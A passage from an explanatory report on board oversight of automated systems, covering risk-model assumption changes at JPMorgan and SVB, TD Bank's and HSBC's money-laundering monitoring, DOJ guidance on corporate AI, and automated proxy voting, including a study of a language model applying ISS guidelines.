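Large banks also face binding rules, but a rule may depend on the bank's own model. Regulation YY required SVB to hold enough liquid assets to cover the outflows its own stress test projected over 30 days. When the bank made the test's assumptions less demanding, it also lowered the amount the law required it to hold. The same regulation required SVB to have a chief risk officer, but the post was vacant for most of 2022.

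The weaker guidance may matter less than expected, because both failures happened under the stronger version. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the faulty model nine months after the 2011 guidance came out. SVB lengthened its deposit assumptions without an adequate independent team to challenge them, and supervisors took months to object. Reviewers are of little use if they cannot stop a change that a senior manager wants. A board could give them that power without regulators' help, for instance by requiring its risk committee to approve every change that lowers a risk figure already close to its limit.

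### AI in risk reports and scenario planning

Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the 2026 guidance applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agents. The guidance can therefore cover only part of a risk report. It covers a machine-learning model's estimate of loan losses, but not the commentary a language model writes beside that estimate or the crises a language model proposes the bank should prepare for. According to KPMG, the regulators plan to request information about AI models, including generative ones and agents.

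Few directors seem to use AI for this work themselves. BriefGlance's *Boardroom Scenario Planning Overwhelmed as AI Adoption Lags* summarises a survey of 200 directors of US public companies. Only 10% were using AI tools for scenario planning (working out how the company would fare in possible futures), although 84% had significantly changed how they did this planning. Their crisis plans most often covered cyber incidents (63%), economic shocks (58%) and changes in regulation (56%).

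Ten per cent is 20 of the 200 people, and if the 200 were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 6% and 14%. The survey also does not measure how much AI contributes to the risk figures that directors receive. A director who has never used a chatbot may be reading scenarios that the risk department drafted with one.

AI could help most when nobody has thought of the right scenario. If asked how SVB might fail, a language model would very likely have generated a scenario in which rising rates hurt technology companies, which then withdrew deposits just as the bank's bonds were losing value. SVB's directors might have learned something from this, since they had set a limit only for falling rates. Its managers would have learned less, because their own risk measure had been over its limit for years.

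The same tool could also have written a credible case for assuming that depositors would stay longer. SVB commissioned a consultant's study of its deposits before it changed that assumption. A language model can produce such an argument in minutes and revise it until it supports the desired figure, so a written justification is now weaker evidence that anyone has thought hard about a change. If software proposes 500 scenarios, someone still has to choose the five that directors will discuss.

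### Records of changed assumptions

The details of the JPMorgan and SVB cases are public because the banks lost so much money that investigators went through their emails and board papers. A bank that changes its assumptions to escape a limit and then has a good year attracts no such attention, so the two cases cannot show how common the practice is. The studies of weakly capitalised banks suggest that the practice is fairly common, but they do not cover what directors saw.

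A regulator could check whether people are changing risk models to get lower figures by collecting a record of every change to the main models at a sample of companies. Each entry would give the date, who asked for the change, how close the risk figure was to its limit, the figure before and after the change on the same holdings, and what the board received. If people were changing models for this reason, changes made soon after a breach of the limit would lower the figure much more often than changes made at other times.

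That pattern alone would not prove bad faith. A model that overstates risk will breach its limits more often, so honest staff would also find more errors of that kind after a breach. Later losses would help to distinguish honest corrections from bad-faith ones. After an honest correction to value at risk, losses should still exceed the new figure on about one day in a hundred. If they exceed it on four or five, the old figure was probably more accurate.

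The board papers would then show how much information directors had. Some boards might have received both figures and approved the change because they shared their managers' appetite for risk. Others might have received only the lower figure, and so had little control over the decision. To show directors the difference at the time, a company could report the old and new figures side by side for three months after every change. JPMorgan's directors would have seen $132 million next to $66 million.

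Companies could also keep a list of rejected scenarios that staff or software had proposed, with the reason for each rejection, and let the risk committee pick a few at random to discuss. At SVB, that list might have included a rise in interest rates, with a note that it would increase the bank's income, as management believed in the first half of 2022. A director who read the note could have asked what the same rise would do to the bank's bonds.

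## Compliance monitoring: who decides which warnings a person reads?

Compliance software discards even more than a risk model does. It processes every payment a company feeds into it and passes on the few that resemble a breach of the law. Compliance staff read those, and directors read a summary of how the staff are coping. The best-documented example is monitoring for money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate money. US law requires this monitoring of banks, and when a bank's monitoring fails badly, the authorities may publish its internal messages, budget decisions and software thresholds.

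### From a payment to the board's summary

*United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), a US Department of Justice court filing that charged a large bank's American parent, describes the usual path from payment to report. The *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the reporting rules, adds detail on deadlines and on what directors receive.

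1. The bank decides which kinds of transaction to feed into the system. A payment outside the feed cannot raise a warning.
2. The software compares each transaction, or a series of them, with "scenarios", which are rules describing suspicious patterns. Newer systems use a statistical model to produce a score instead.
3. If the amount or score passes a threshold, the system raises a warning.
4. An analyst reads the warning and either closes it or sends it on for investigation.
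5. If the investigators find the activity suspicious, the bank reports it to FinCEN, generally within 30 days of detecting it.
6. The board gets a summary, which may show little more than whether the analysts are keeping up, in red, yellow or green.

Analysts have discretion only from step 4 onwards. By then, whoever chose the feed, the scenarios and the thresholds has already decided which warnings the analysts will read.

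### How a staffing budget sets the threshold

Suppose the hotel bank handles one million transactions a month, of which 1,000 are suspicious. An analyst takes half an hour to read a warning and works 150 hours a month. The bank can choose between two thresholds.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious transactions caught | 90% | 70% |
| Innocent transactions that raise a false alarm | 2% | 0.5% |
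| True warnings | 900 | 700 |
| False warnings | 19,980 | 4,995 |
| Total warnings to read | 20,880 | 5,695 |
| Suspicious transactions missed | 100 | 300 |
| Analysts needed | 70 | 19 |

With a 2% false-alarm rate, only one warning in 23 is true, because innocent transactions are so common. Real systems may be about this inaccurate. Google Cloud (2023) said more than 95% of their warnings prove false at first review, though it was launching a product to replace those systems.

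If the bank employs 20 analysts, they can read 6,000 warnings a month. Under the looser threshold, that is less than a third of the warnings, and analysts reading them in no particular order would find about 259 suspicious transactions. Under the stricter threshold they would find 700, so the stricter threshold makes more sense for a department of that size. An executive who sets the department's budget therefore in effect sets the threshold too, perhaps without knowing that it exists.

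With the looser threshold and 51 more analysts, the bank would catch another 200 suspicious transactions a month. If each analyst costs $100,000 a year, that is about $2,100 for every additional suspicious transaction caught. Directors can form a view on whether this is worth paying without knowing statistics, but somebody has to ask them. A summary that tracks only unread warnings does not show them this choice. It turns red if the bank loosens the threshold without hiring anyone and green again if the bank tightens it, and it leaves out the 300 missed transactions in both cases.

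### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy, including conspiracy to launder money. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* describes a $1.8 billion resolution. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's automated system did not monitor 92% of its transactions by number, or 74% by value, which left about $18.3 trillion in transactions unmonitored.

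The transactions that TD Bank did not monitor included domestic transfers over ACH, the network that carries wages and bill payments, as well as most cheques and transfers between accounts at the bank. Much of this activity was surely harmless, and the Department of Justice calls it a mix of lower and higher risks. But three money-laundering networks moved about $670 million through the bank. One launderer tried many banks and put most of his money through TD because he found its procedures the most permissive.

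People had made these choices, and colleagues had objected to them. According to FinCEN, when the bank installed the system in 2008, it used some of the vendor's standard scenarios without considering whether they suited its business. The bank soon restricted the kinds of payment the system screened. In 2012 American compliance staff proposed a scenario for domestic ACH transfers, but an executive in the group's global anti-money-laundering department rejected it. Another employee raised the gap in 2019 and 2020, also without success.

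Money was the main reason. Senior executives expected each department's budget to stay the same from year to year, which the bank called a "flat cost paradigm". The Department of Justice charged that almost all of the few changes the bank made to its scenarios were meant to reduce the number of warnings, and so the cost of reading them. Executives reviewing the list of high-risk countries approved only changes that would not increase false alarms, so staff could remove a country but not add one. A later review found that adding every high-risk country to the scenarios for cash machines would have raised monthly warnings by more than 250%.

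Some monitoring had little practical effect. In 2020 the bank added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. One of them raised a warning when a personal account received at least $10,000 within five business days. Zelle customers could move no more than $10,000 in 30 days, so the scenario could hardly ever apply to them. The bank still cited these scenarios to a regulator as examples of its Zelle monitoring, without mentioning the thresholds.

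A bank can check a threshold by having staff read a sample of transactions that fell just below it. If many of them are suspicious, the threshold is too high. A senior compliance executive told an internal committee that TD ran this check for every scenario, unlike another bank that had just got into trouble for stopping. By then TD had effectively stopped too, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

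### Reports in red, yellow and green

TD's directors knew that something was wrong. From 2016 to 2019, reports to the boards of the bank and its American parent consistently showed the backlog of unread warnings in red. The parent's board also heard that the department was short of staff and a software upgrade was late. FinCEN concluded that the parent's board did not act in time, although the executive responsible had kept presenting overly optimistic forecasts. The boards also received the internal auditors' findings, including one in 2020 that the bank had no procedure for deciding when to add a scenario, a problem the OCC had raised seven years earlier.

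The directors seem to have heard much less about payments that could not raise a warning. FinCEN found no evidence that, until late in the period, anyone had told the boards or executive management about the scenarios left switched off for years or the lack of testing. Even a director who asked for the right document might have been misled, because the bank's assessments after 2017 wrongly listed ACH payments as covered, and nobody had tested whether they were.

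In 2023 the bank compared its old system with the one it was about to install. The new system would cover another $220 billion of transactions a month, and the bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many compliance staff. Executives saw at least four presentations on the difference over the following months, but they did not tell regulators or add temporary controls until a regulator found out.

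TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreements. It neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's account, including much of the detail about the boards. FinCEN also worked largely from records, which would not show concerns that people raised with directors in casual conversation.

The case is closer to Enriques and Zetzsche's argument that managers govern through software than to the idea that software itself governs. Staff could read the scenarios, saw what was missing and proposed remedies, but managers rejected those remedies. The directors had received years of red reports about understaffing, and their oversight duty included responding to such warnings, so they were not quite the unwitting "puppets" of Enriques and Zetzsche's argument.

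FinCEN fined the bank $1.3 billion and ordered an independent review of who had failed to escalate problems. The OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced a further penalty of $450 million. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, the OCC's order bars the bank from paying a dividend until its board has certified the bank's progress and justified the resources it gives to compliance. Directors who sign that certificate take responsibility for the number of analysts and, indirectly, for the thresholds.

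### HSBC's machine-learning system

TD used fixed rules. A machine-learning model can combine many signs of laundering that are each too weak to justify a rule, so it might find more laundering with fewer false alarms. HSBC, one of the largest British banks, has made the most prominent claims for this approach.

AML Intelligence (2025) reports that the bank first kept its rules and added a model to score the warnings they produced. The score determined whether a person would investigate. Such a model can save analysts a lot of reading, but it can't find payments that the rules didn't flag.

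HSBC then worked with Google on a system that looks for suspicious activity itself. The bank began using it in Britain in the second half of 2021, and in Mexico and Singapore a year later, according to Celent's *HSBC*, a write-up of an industry award. HSBC claims in *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* that it finds two to four times as much financial crime as before, with 60% fewer false positives. Google Cloud's product page, *Anti Money Laundering AI*, repeats both figures with the footnote "As measured by HSBC". An HSBC article on Google Cloud's website applies the 60% to all warnings instead of only the false ones.

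Either version would be a large improvement. If the old rules had produced 10,000 warnings, 200 of them true, the new system would produce between 4,000 and about 4,700, of which 400 to 800 would be true. The share of true warnings would rise from 2% to between 9% and 20%. The bank could catch more true cases and spend less, whereas moving a threshold improves one only by worsening the other.

But all these figures come from the bank that helped develop the system or the company that sells it, not from a regulator or an outside researcher. They also compare the model only with HSBC's previous system, so they don't show what share of suspicious transactions it catches. Finding 800 instead of 200 is excellent if there were 1,000 to find, but less impressive if there were 10,000.

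Machine learning also leaves the bank to decide what data goes into the model. If TD had connected the same model to the same feed, the model would have scored the same 8% of transactions. A bank that trains a model on cases its old rules caught may also teach it to look for similar ones. HSBC says its system can recognise suspicious activity without being told what to look for, which would reduce this second problem, but the model still depends on the data the bank supplies.

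Celent reports that the system cut the time HSBC's British business needed to re-examine 24 months of activity from about a month to a few days. This benefit is less advertised but may matter more for control, because a board that wants to know what another threshold would have caught could get an answer before its next meeting.

### Agents that close warnings

An AI agent can take over the analyst's first reading at step 4, closing the warnings it classes as false and passing on the rest. The hotel bank would then have enough analysts to use the looser threshold. If the agent correctly closes 80% of the 19,980 false warnings and wrongly closes 10% of the 900 true ones, it leaves 3,996 false warnings and 810 true ones. Sixteen analysts can read these 4,806 warnings. The bank would catch 110 more suspicious transactions with fewer analysts than it needs under the stricter threshold.

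The argument depends on these error rates, which are invented. If the agent wrongly closed 30% of the true warnings, the bank would catch only 630, fewer than with the stricter threshold and no agent. To estimate the agent's actual error rate, people at the bank must reopen a random sample of closed warnings without seeing the agent's reasons. At the 10% error rate, about six in every thousand closed warnings would be true, so a monthly check of fifty files would usually find none of them and reassure the bank.

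An agent's mistakes are easier to find than those caused by a payment threshold, because somebody can reopen a warning the agent closed, while a payment below the threshold leaves no file. This is no longer true if the bank keeps only a count of closed warnings. When the Department of Justice (2026) announced new guidance on 3 December 2026, it quoted an official who urged companies to limit agents' authority, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing. For the hotel bank, limiting authority might mean letting the agent close warnings about small payments but not about customers the bank already considers high-risk.

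### US prosecutors' questions about compliance software

When a company has broken the law, federal prosecutors consider how good its compliance programme was before they decide on charges and penalties. Their main guide is the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, last revised in September 2024. Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar (2026), in *AI and Corporate Compliance*, still based their advice to companies on that version in March 2026.

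The guide poses questions and is explicitly not a checklist. Prosecutors may ask how a company monitors and tests its AI, how quickly it can correct the AI's decisions, and what baseline of human decision-making it uses to assess them. They may also ask how it measures the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of its models.

The same system can score very differently on those three measures. Recall is the share of suspicious transactions that the system catches. Precision is the share of warnings that are true. Accuracy is the share of all transactions that the system classifies correctly. With the looser threshold, the hotel bank's system has 90% recall, 4% precision and 98.0% accuracy. With the stricter one, it has 70% recall, 12% precision and 99.5% accuracy. A system that never raised a warning would be 99.9% accurate, because 999,000 of the million transactions are legitimate. A director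 who hears only that the software is "over 99% accurate" therefore cannot tell whether it catches any suspicious transactions.

Under the guide, prosecutors may also ask whether anyone refused the compliance department's requests for resources, and on what grounds. They may compare the technology a company uses to find business with the technology it uses to detect wrongdoing. TD would have done poorly on both points. In October 2026 the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division said it was critically important that boards and senior executives approve ample resources for compliance (Appel, 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*).

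The DOJ's nine-page guidance memo of 3 December 2026 covers companies that develop or use advanced AI (Compliance Week, *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance*, 2026). Companies should be ready to explain what their AI has authority to do, which tools they use to track its risks, and how management learns of incidents (Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, 2026). Prosecutors will consider whether a company's leaders appear to understand those risks. Instructing an AI to follow the law is not enough to show that a compliance programme is effective.

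The memo creates no new legal obligations. Unplanned behaviour by an AI is not enough to make a company criminally liable, and prosecutors may give credit for a well-resourced programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. A board therefore has some reason to learn how its monitoring works, but less than a binding rule would give it. The memo also lets a company decide how many suspicious transactions it is prepared to miss.

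### Finding what raised no warning

There is a very strong case for using monitoring software rather than having people read payments unaided. The hotel bank's 20 analysts could read 6,000 of the million transactions each month. If those were chosen at random, about six would be suspicious. The same analysts find 700 suspicious transactions with the stricter threshold.

People also ignore warnings they receive. In 2020 a TD report on the bank's largest users of cash included a supposed clothing company that was handling $8 million to $20 million a quarter, and an analyst drew attention to it. The executive responsible responded only by asking to receive the report quarterly instead of monthly. The company belonged to the largest of the three laundering networks, whose leader also gave branch staff more than $57,000 in gift cards.

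Employees at TD noticed things that the software was not set to find. In 2021 one of them referred some odd transactions that turned out to have strong signs of human trafficking. The automated system had raised no warning about them, partly because it had no suitable scenario for Zelle transfers. A bank that cut its branch staff's training because it had bought better software would lose this source of warnings.

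Banks could measure how many suspicious transactions the software fails to flag, but doing so would be expensive. Under the stricter threshold, 300 suspicious transactions are spread among 994,305 that raised no warning. If auditors read a random thousand of those, there is roughly a three in four chance that they will find none. Sampling just below the threshold is more efficient, but it would never have exposed TD's ACH problem, because payments outside the feed were never compared with the threshold. Auditors would do better to take a separate sample from each type of payment, with larger samples where the bank has no scenarios.

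Police inquiries are another source. Whenever investigators ask about a customer, a bank can check whether its software had already raised a warning and, if so, what happened to it. TD reported one laundering network only after law enforcement alerted it. By then, the network's accounts had been open for over 13 months and had moved nearly $120 million. Such cases are a biased sample, since police may miss the same schemes that banks do, but they do not depend on the bank's own thresholds.

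If regulators collected these checks from several banks, they could also see where the missed cases had dropped out. Cases that were outside the feed, or covered by a scenario that someone had switched off, would suggest a problem with managers and their budgets. Warnings that an analyst or agent had wrongly closed would suggest a problem with the first review. If most of the missed payments had scored low in a well-tested model that had good data, the software would be the weak point, and more analysts would not help much unless the bank also lowered the threshold for warnings.

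## Shareholder voting: do automated recommendations decide the result?

A company's board has no say over the software that investors use to vote on its directors, its executives' pay or a merger. *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the professors John Matsusaka and Chong Shu, reports that two proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, serve more than 90% of the US market for voting advice. In robo-voting, the advisers' platforms submit investors' ballots without anyone reviewing them. Critics say this lets two firms that own no shares themselves decide corporate elections.

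### From a voting policy to a submitted ballot

Matsusaka and Shu note that Vanguard, which runs some of the largest index funds, voted on nearly 169,000 items in 2018. In *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2024) use Glass Lewis's records to show how the firm's clients handle large numbers of votes.

1. Before the season of annual meetings, the investor adopts a voting policy. It can take the adviser's standard policy, known as the benchmark, or a ready-made alternative, such as one for public pension funds. It can also work out rules of its own with the adviser.
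2. The adviser applies the policy to each proposal and recommends a vote.
3. The platform pre-fills the ballot with those recommendations.
4. Someone at the fund may change the ballot or submit it by hand. If nobody does, and the fund has switched on automatic submission, the platform submits the ballot on a preset date. For most funds that is four days before the meeting.

Suppose a voting policy is to oppose any director who sits on more than five boards. Shareholders who follow it will vote against a director of the hotel bank who sits on six, however good she is. A fund that cares about the climate may have added an exception for boards that oversee climate risk well, in which case it will vote for her.

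Human analysts at ISS and Glass Lewis have traditionally written the voting recommendations under published guidelines, and software has delivered them. The robo-voting that worried regulators in the 2010s therefore meant automatically submitting votes that followed human advice. An AI system can read the proposal and write the recommendation itself, but a person may still review it before the fund votes. Nearly all the evidence on real elections concerns recommendations written by human analysts.

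### The effect of a negative recommendation

ISS tends to oppose proposals that shareholders would dislike anyway, so a low vote after a negative recommendation does not prove that ISS caused it. Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, avoided this problem by using a cut-off in ISS's guidelines. They studied "say on pay" votes, in which shareholders approve or reject executives' pay, in 2010 and 2011. ISS examined pay more closely at companies whose one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below the median for their industry. Companies just below the cut-off closely resembled those just above it but were more likely to get a negative recommendation. By comparing votes at the two groups, they estimated that a negative recommendation cut support by 25 percentage points.

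A 25-point drop in support would defeat a pay plan that would otherwise have won 70% of the vote, but not one that would have won 90%. Say-on-pay votes are advisory in the United States, so a board may keep a plan that shareholders have rejected, though directors may then lose votes when they stand for re-election.

The estimate applies to companies near the median, in years when most investors had little experience of voting on pay. It also does not show why investors voted as ISS recommended. Some may have followed the recommendation without thinking, and others read ISS's report and agreed.

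### How often nobody reviews the ballot

Matsusaka and Shu examined more than 65 million votes that 14,582 mutual funds cast from 2008 to 2021. Funds publish their votes but seldom name their proxy adviser, so the researchers inferred the adviser from the format of each fund's filings. They counted a fund family (all the funds that one company runs) as a robo-voter in any year when at least 99% of its votes matched its adviser's recommendations or management's.

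In 2021 about a third of fund families met this test. About 22% voted with ISS, 4% with Glass Lewis and 6% with management. With a cut-off of 99.9%, the total fell to 20%. But these families were mostly small, and in recent years they cast only about 2% of the votes in an average election. Their share was larger than the winning margin in fewer than 2% of elections.

Matsusaka and Shu think their estimate of robo-voting is too low. They had no data on pension funds, which they suspect robo-vote a good deal, and they could not count funds that study a few subjects and delegate the rest.

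Hu and colleagues examined how 333 institutions and 25,046 funds submitted their ballots for more than 31,000 meetings of US companies between 2011 and 2017. People submitted 36% of the ballots by hand, and the platform submitted the rest.

The two studies counted different things, which helps explain the gap between this result and the 2%. Matsusaka and Shu looked for almost perfect agreement with an adviser or management, and measured it by votes cast. Hu and colleagues counted ballots, so a small client account had the same weight as a giant fund. They also included ballots that followed an investor's own rules, and there were many of these because about 80% of the funds received customised recommendations.

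| Automatically submitted ballots that matched Glass Lewis's benchmark on every item | Funds using the benchmark | Funds with a custom policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All meetings | 95.4% | 74.5% |
| Meetings with an environmental or social proposal | About 95% | 58.6% |
| Meetings with a governance proposal | About 95% | 62.6% |

(The first column would be 100% if the researchers could identify automatic ballots perfectly. They had to infer them from the date of submission.)

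When a fund departs from Glass Lewis on a quarter of its ballots, it may do so without anyone looking at them, though an outsider might conclude that its staff had thought about each one. These figures suggest that the deliberation often happened earlier, when the investor wrote its policy, although critics describe such voting as participation without deliberation. The amount of deliberation varied. About 55% of institutions used custom policies for at least some of their funds, and roughly half of those had made only a few changes to the benchmark. Larger institutions tended to change more.

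Funds submitted a larger share of ballots by hand when a vote was likely to matter. That share was about six percentage points higher when Glass Lewis opposed management on at least one item, and more than 13 points higher for special meetings, which companies call outside the annual schedule. Funds with custom policies shifted their attention towards contentious meetings more than other funds did. Hu and colleagues think a custom policy frees staff from routine votes, though they acknowledge that investors who care more about voting may be the ones who customise.

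Submitting a ballot by hand doesn't reliably show how closely someone has read it. An employee can approve a page of pre-filled votes in seconds, or read a ballot carefully, agree with it and let the platform submit it. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considered requiring platforms to disable pre-filled ballots and automatic submission, but decided against it. Hu and colleagues argue that such a ban could backfire, because staff who had to click through every routine item would have less time for a contested merger.

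### When 2% of the votes is enough

Suppose the hotel bank's shareholders cast 100 million votes on a pay plan, which needs more votes for than against to pass. Funds that follow the same policy submit two million of those votes automatically.

| The other 98 million votes | If the policy opposes the plan | If the policy supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million for, 33 million against | Passes, 65 to 35 | Passes, 67 to 33 |
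| 49.5 million for, 48.5 million against | Fails, 49.5 to 50.5 | Passes, 51.5 to 48.5 |

The automatic votes decide the result only when the other shareholders are less than two million votes apart. In that case, whoever wrote the policy effectively decides the result. Customisation makes this less likely, because the votes of funds following different policies would partly cancel out. Fund staff are also most likely to override the pre-filled ballot when a vote is close.

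Two million votes can shift support for the plan by only two percentage points, whereas Malenko and Shen found an effect of 25 points. Robo-voting was, if anything, less common in 2010 and 2011 than later, and even heavy robo-voting by pension funds seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of ISS's influence on pay votes therefore probably came from investors who did not follow all its recommendations. They may have found its reports convincing, or delegated only their votes on pay. If so, a ban on automatic submission would have left much of that influence intact.

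### Boards that change pay plans before the vote

A voting policy also influences companies before anyone votes, and election results don't capture this. In *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms*, Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2015) studied a large sample of US companies facing their first compulsory say-on-pay votes in 2011. A substantial number changed their pay programmes before the vote in ways that matched the proxy advisers' known preferences. On average, the companies' share prices reacted negatively to the changes. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal concluded that the advisers' influence had led boards to make decisions that left shareholders worse off.

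This is more directly relevant to directors' control than the number of close elections. Suppose the hotel bank's directors want to pay the chief executive in shares that she must hold for ten years, so that she considers storm risk as well as next year's profit. If the adviser's policy is to favor annual performance targets, the directors may drop the idea. The adviser then supports the new plan, 92% of shareholders approve it, and no one can tell from the result that the board wanted a different one. The board is like Aghion and Tirole's subordinates, who may never propose what they expect a superior to refuse.

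A good reply to this is that directors are supposed to consider what shareholders want. A board that drops an overgenerous plan because shareholders would reject it has not lost any control it ought to have. The fall in share prices is some evidence against this view, but investors may have taken a hurried change as a sign of other trouble at the company.

The reply is weaker if the policy does not represent the shareholders' views. Hu and colleagues found that Glass Lewis's clients tended to be more lenient toward management on pay and board composition than its benchmark was. A board that designed its pay plan to satisfy the benchmark may therefore have been trying to meet a stricter standard than many of its voting investors would have applied.

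### US policy since 2025

Regulators did much to create the proxy advice business they now criticise. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, the head of the SEC's investment management division traced the business back to 1988, when the Department of Labor told pension managers that voting was part of their duty to clients. The SEC adopted the same principle in a 2003 rule, and fund managers came to believe that they had to vote every share. SEC staff letters, since withdrawn, then indicated that managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by leaving the vote to a proxy adviser. He said the adviser's recommendation became the default for many managers, and "we all know how much effort it takes" to override a default.

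Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing benchmark recommendations and offer only customised advice. About a fifth of the funds that Hu and colleagues studied had relied on the benchmark alone, and such funds will need to choose a policy. Some may pick a ready-made policy, as a few funds in the study had. Those few submitted most of their ballots automatically, so the end of the benchmark could make voting more varied without adding human review. Boards will also lose one of the two standards they wrote their pay plans to meet.

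On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against "politically-motivated" proxy advisers. According to The Daily Upside, it named ISS and Glass Lewis and directed the SEC, the Department of Labor and the Federal Trade Commission to increase oversight of proxy advisers. The SEC's tasks included considering whether proxy advisers should register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. It also had to consider whether fund managers who use the same proxy adviser might count as a group acting together, which can bring extra disclosure duties.

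A year later, at the start of December 2026, the SEC issued its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. It says a fund manager and a client may agree, with the client's informed consent, that the manager will not vote, will only abstain, or will vote only on certain matters. A manager who does vote should still investigate enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said on 3 December that managers remain responsible for their votes even when they use a proxy adviser (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026).

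Several alternatives to proxy advice are just as automatic. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, describes "mirror voting", in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders, so no one at the fund has to judge the proposal. Mirror voting also gives the other shareholders' votes more weight. If index funds with 20% of the votes mirror the other 80%, the two million automatic votes at the hotel bank make up 2.5% of the votes that decide the result instead of 2%.

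Under "pass-through voting", a fund's investors state their preferences or choose from a menu of voting policies, and the fund votes in proportion to their choices. Almazora reports that 507,000 people were using Vanguard's programme at the end of July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier, with $151.3 billion invested. Weighted by assets, 38% chose a policy aligned with the company's board and 28% chose the funds' usual policy. Most of these investors decide whose judgment to follow without ever seeing the proposals.

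The SEC's staff have also allowed companies to collect automatic votes from individual shareholders, who can give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). Exxon Mobil got permission in September 2025, and a year later, in a letter to Tesla, the staff extended it to any company that runs its programme the same way. Companies need not offer an instruction to vote against the board, and James McRitchie, an activist shareholder, called the design "blatantly one-sided".

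These programmes could eventually matter more than robo-voting by mutual funds, because individuals vote only about 30% of their shares, compared with roughly 77% for institutions. At Goldman Sachs in 2025, about a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in bonuses for two executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. For every 100 shares, there were therefore about 50 votes for the bonuses and 25 against. If the holders of half the unvoted shares had backed the board, opposition would have fallen from 33% to 29%. In a closer contest, with 36 votes for and 39 against, the board would need only four of the 25 unvoted shares to win. Companies made little use of the programmes in the 2026 season, but Tesla's version lets shareholders enrol at any time of year.

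Government policy is also reducing the number of proposals put to a vote, and therefore the number that a voting policy can affect. In September 2026 the SEC proposed *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), which would leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own documents. Shareholders had already submitted fewer proposals in 2026, 789 compared with 951 the year before, according to figures that Almazora quotes from Broadridge, a company that handles much of the voting process.

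### ISS's influence in the 2026 season

Large companies still had reason to care what ISS recommended. *ISS Maintains Influence on 2026 Voting Outcomes* (Morrison, 2026) summarises an analysis by the consulting firm Teneo of votes at S&P 500 annual meetings in the first half of 2026. When ISS opposed management, the vote against management often matched or exceeded its 2025 level, especially in pay votes and on environmental and social proposals, where ISS opposed management less often than before. ISS opposed management more often in uncontested director elections and on governance proposals, and its recommendations made less difference to those votes.

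This pattern could have arisen without any change in ISS's influence. If ISS opposes fewer pay plans, the ones it still opposes are probably the worst, and shareholders would have disliked them anyway. If it opposes more directors, the average case against a director is probably milder. Unlike Malenko and Shen's cut-off, Teneo's comparison does not separate ISS's effect from the quality of the proposals. But the comparison does make it unlikely that investors stopped listening to ISS in 2026. Teneo advises companies to keep watching ISS's policies, and boards that do will presumably keep adjusting their pay plans.

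### An AI that applies ISS's guidelines

In a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), finance professors Matthew Souther and Choonsik Lee describe testing whether AI could do the analysts' part of the job. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta language model that is now well behind the best, recommend a vote for or against each of more than 5,000 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021. For each proposal, they gave the model the sponsor's statement, management's reply and the relevant ISS guideline. They set the model to give the same answer whenever it received the same text, so anyone could repeat the test.

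The AI agreed with ISS about 74% of the time. If each had supported 60% of the proposals at random, they would have agreed on 52%, so the model was applying something like ISS's standards. Agreement was higher where the guideline was explicit. In 2010, fewer than 15% of the guidelines that applied to these proposals called for a case-by-case judgment, but by 2021 nearly 45% did. As the guidelines grow vaguer, checking whether ISS has followed them becomes harder.

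Souther and Lee also found that the AI's recommendation predicted shareholder support better than a positive recommendation from ISS did. Predicting a vote is different from giving good advice on it, so this finding alone is not a reason to replace ISS. Shareholders may approve a proposal that harms the company, and an adviser who warned them against it would predict the vote badly. The model may also have had an unfair advantage, since Meta trained it after all these votes and its training data could have included news of some results.

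A better test of the advice would compare companies where a proposal narrowly passed with companies where a similar one narrowly failed. If the AI's advice is good, companies should do better when a proposal it supported passes. The study found that companies were more likely to have a later environmental or social incident when the AI had supported an environmental or social proposal, while ISS's recommendations did not predict such incidents. The model therefore seems to detect real risks, though this does not show that passing the proposal would have reduced them.

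In the study, the AI was more likely to support a shareholder proposal that ISS opposed if the company had disclosed hiring a governance consultant. This could reflect a conflict of interest, since ISS sells consulting to companies as well as advice to their shareholders. But the consultants may have worked for firms other than ISS, and they may simply have helped management explain its case to ISS's analysts, who can consider more than the two statements given to the model. Souther and Lee do not claim that anyone bought a recommendation, and they propose AI as a benchmark for checking human advisers, not as a replacement.

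### Proxy IQ and the missing override rate

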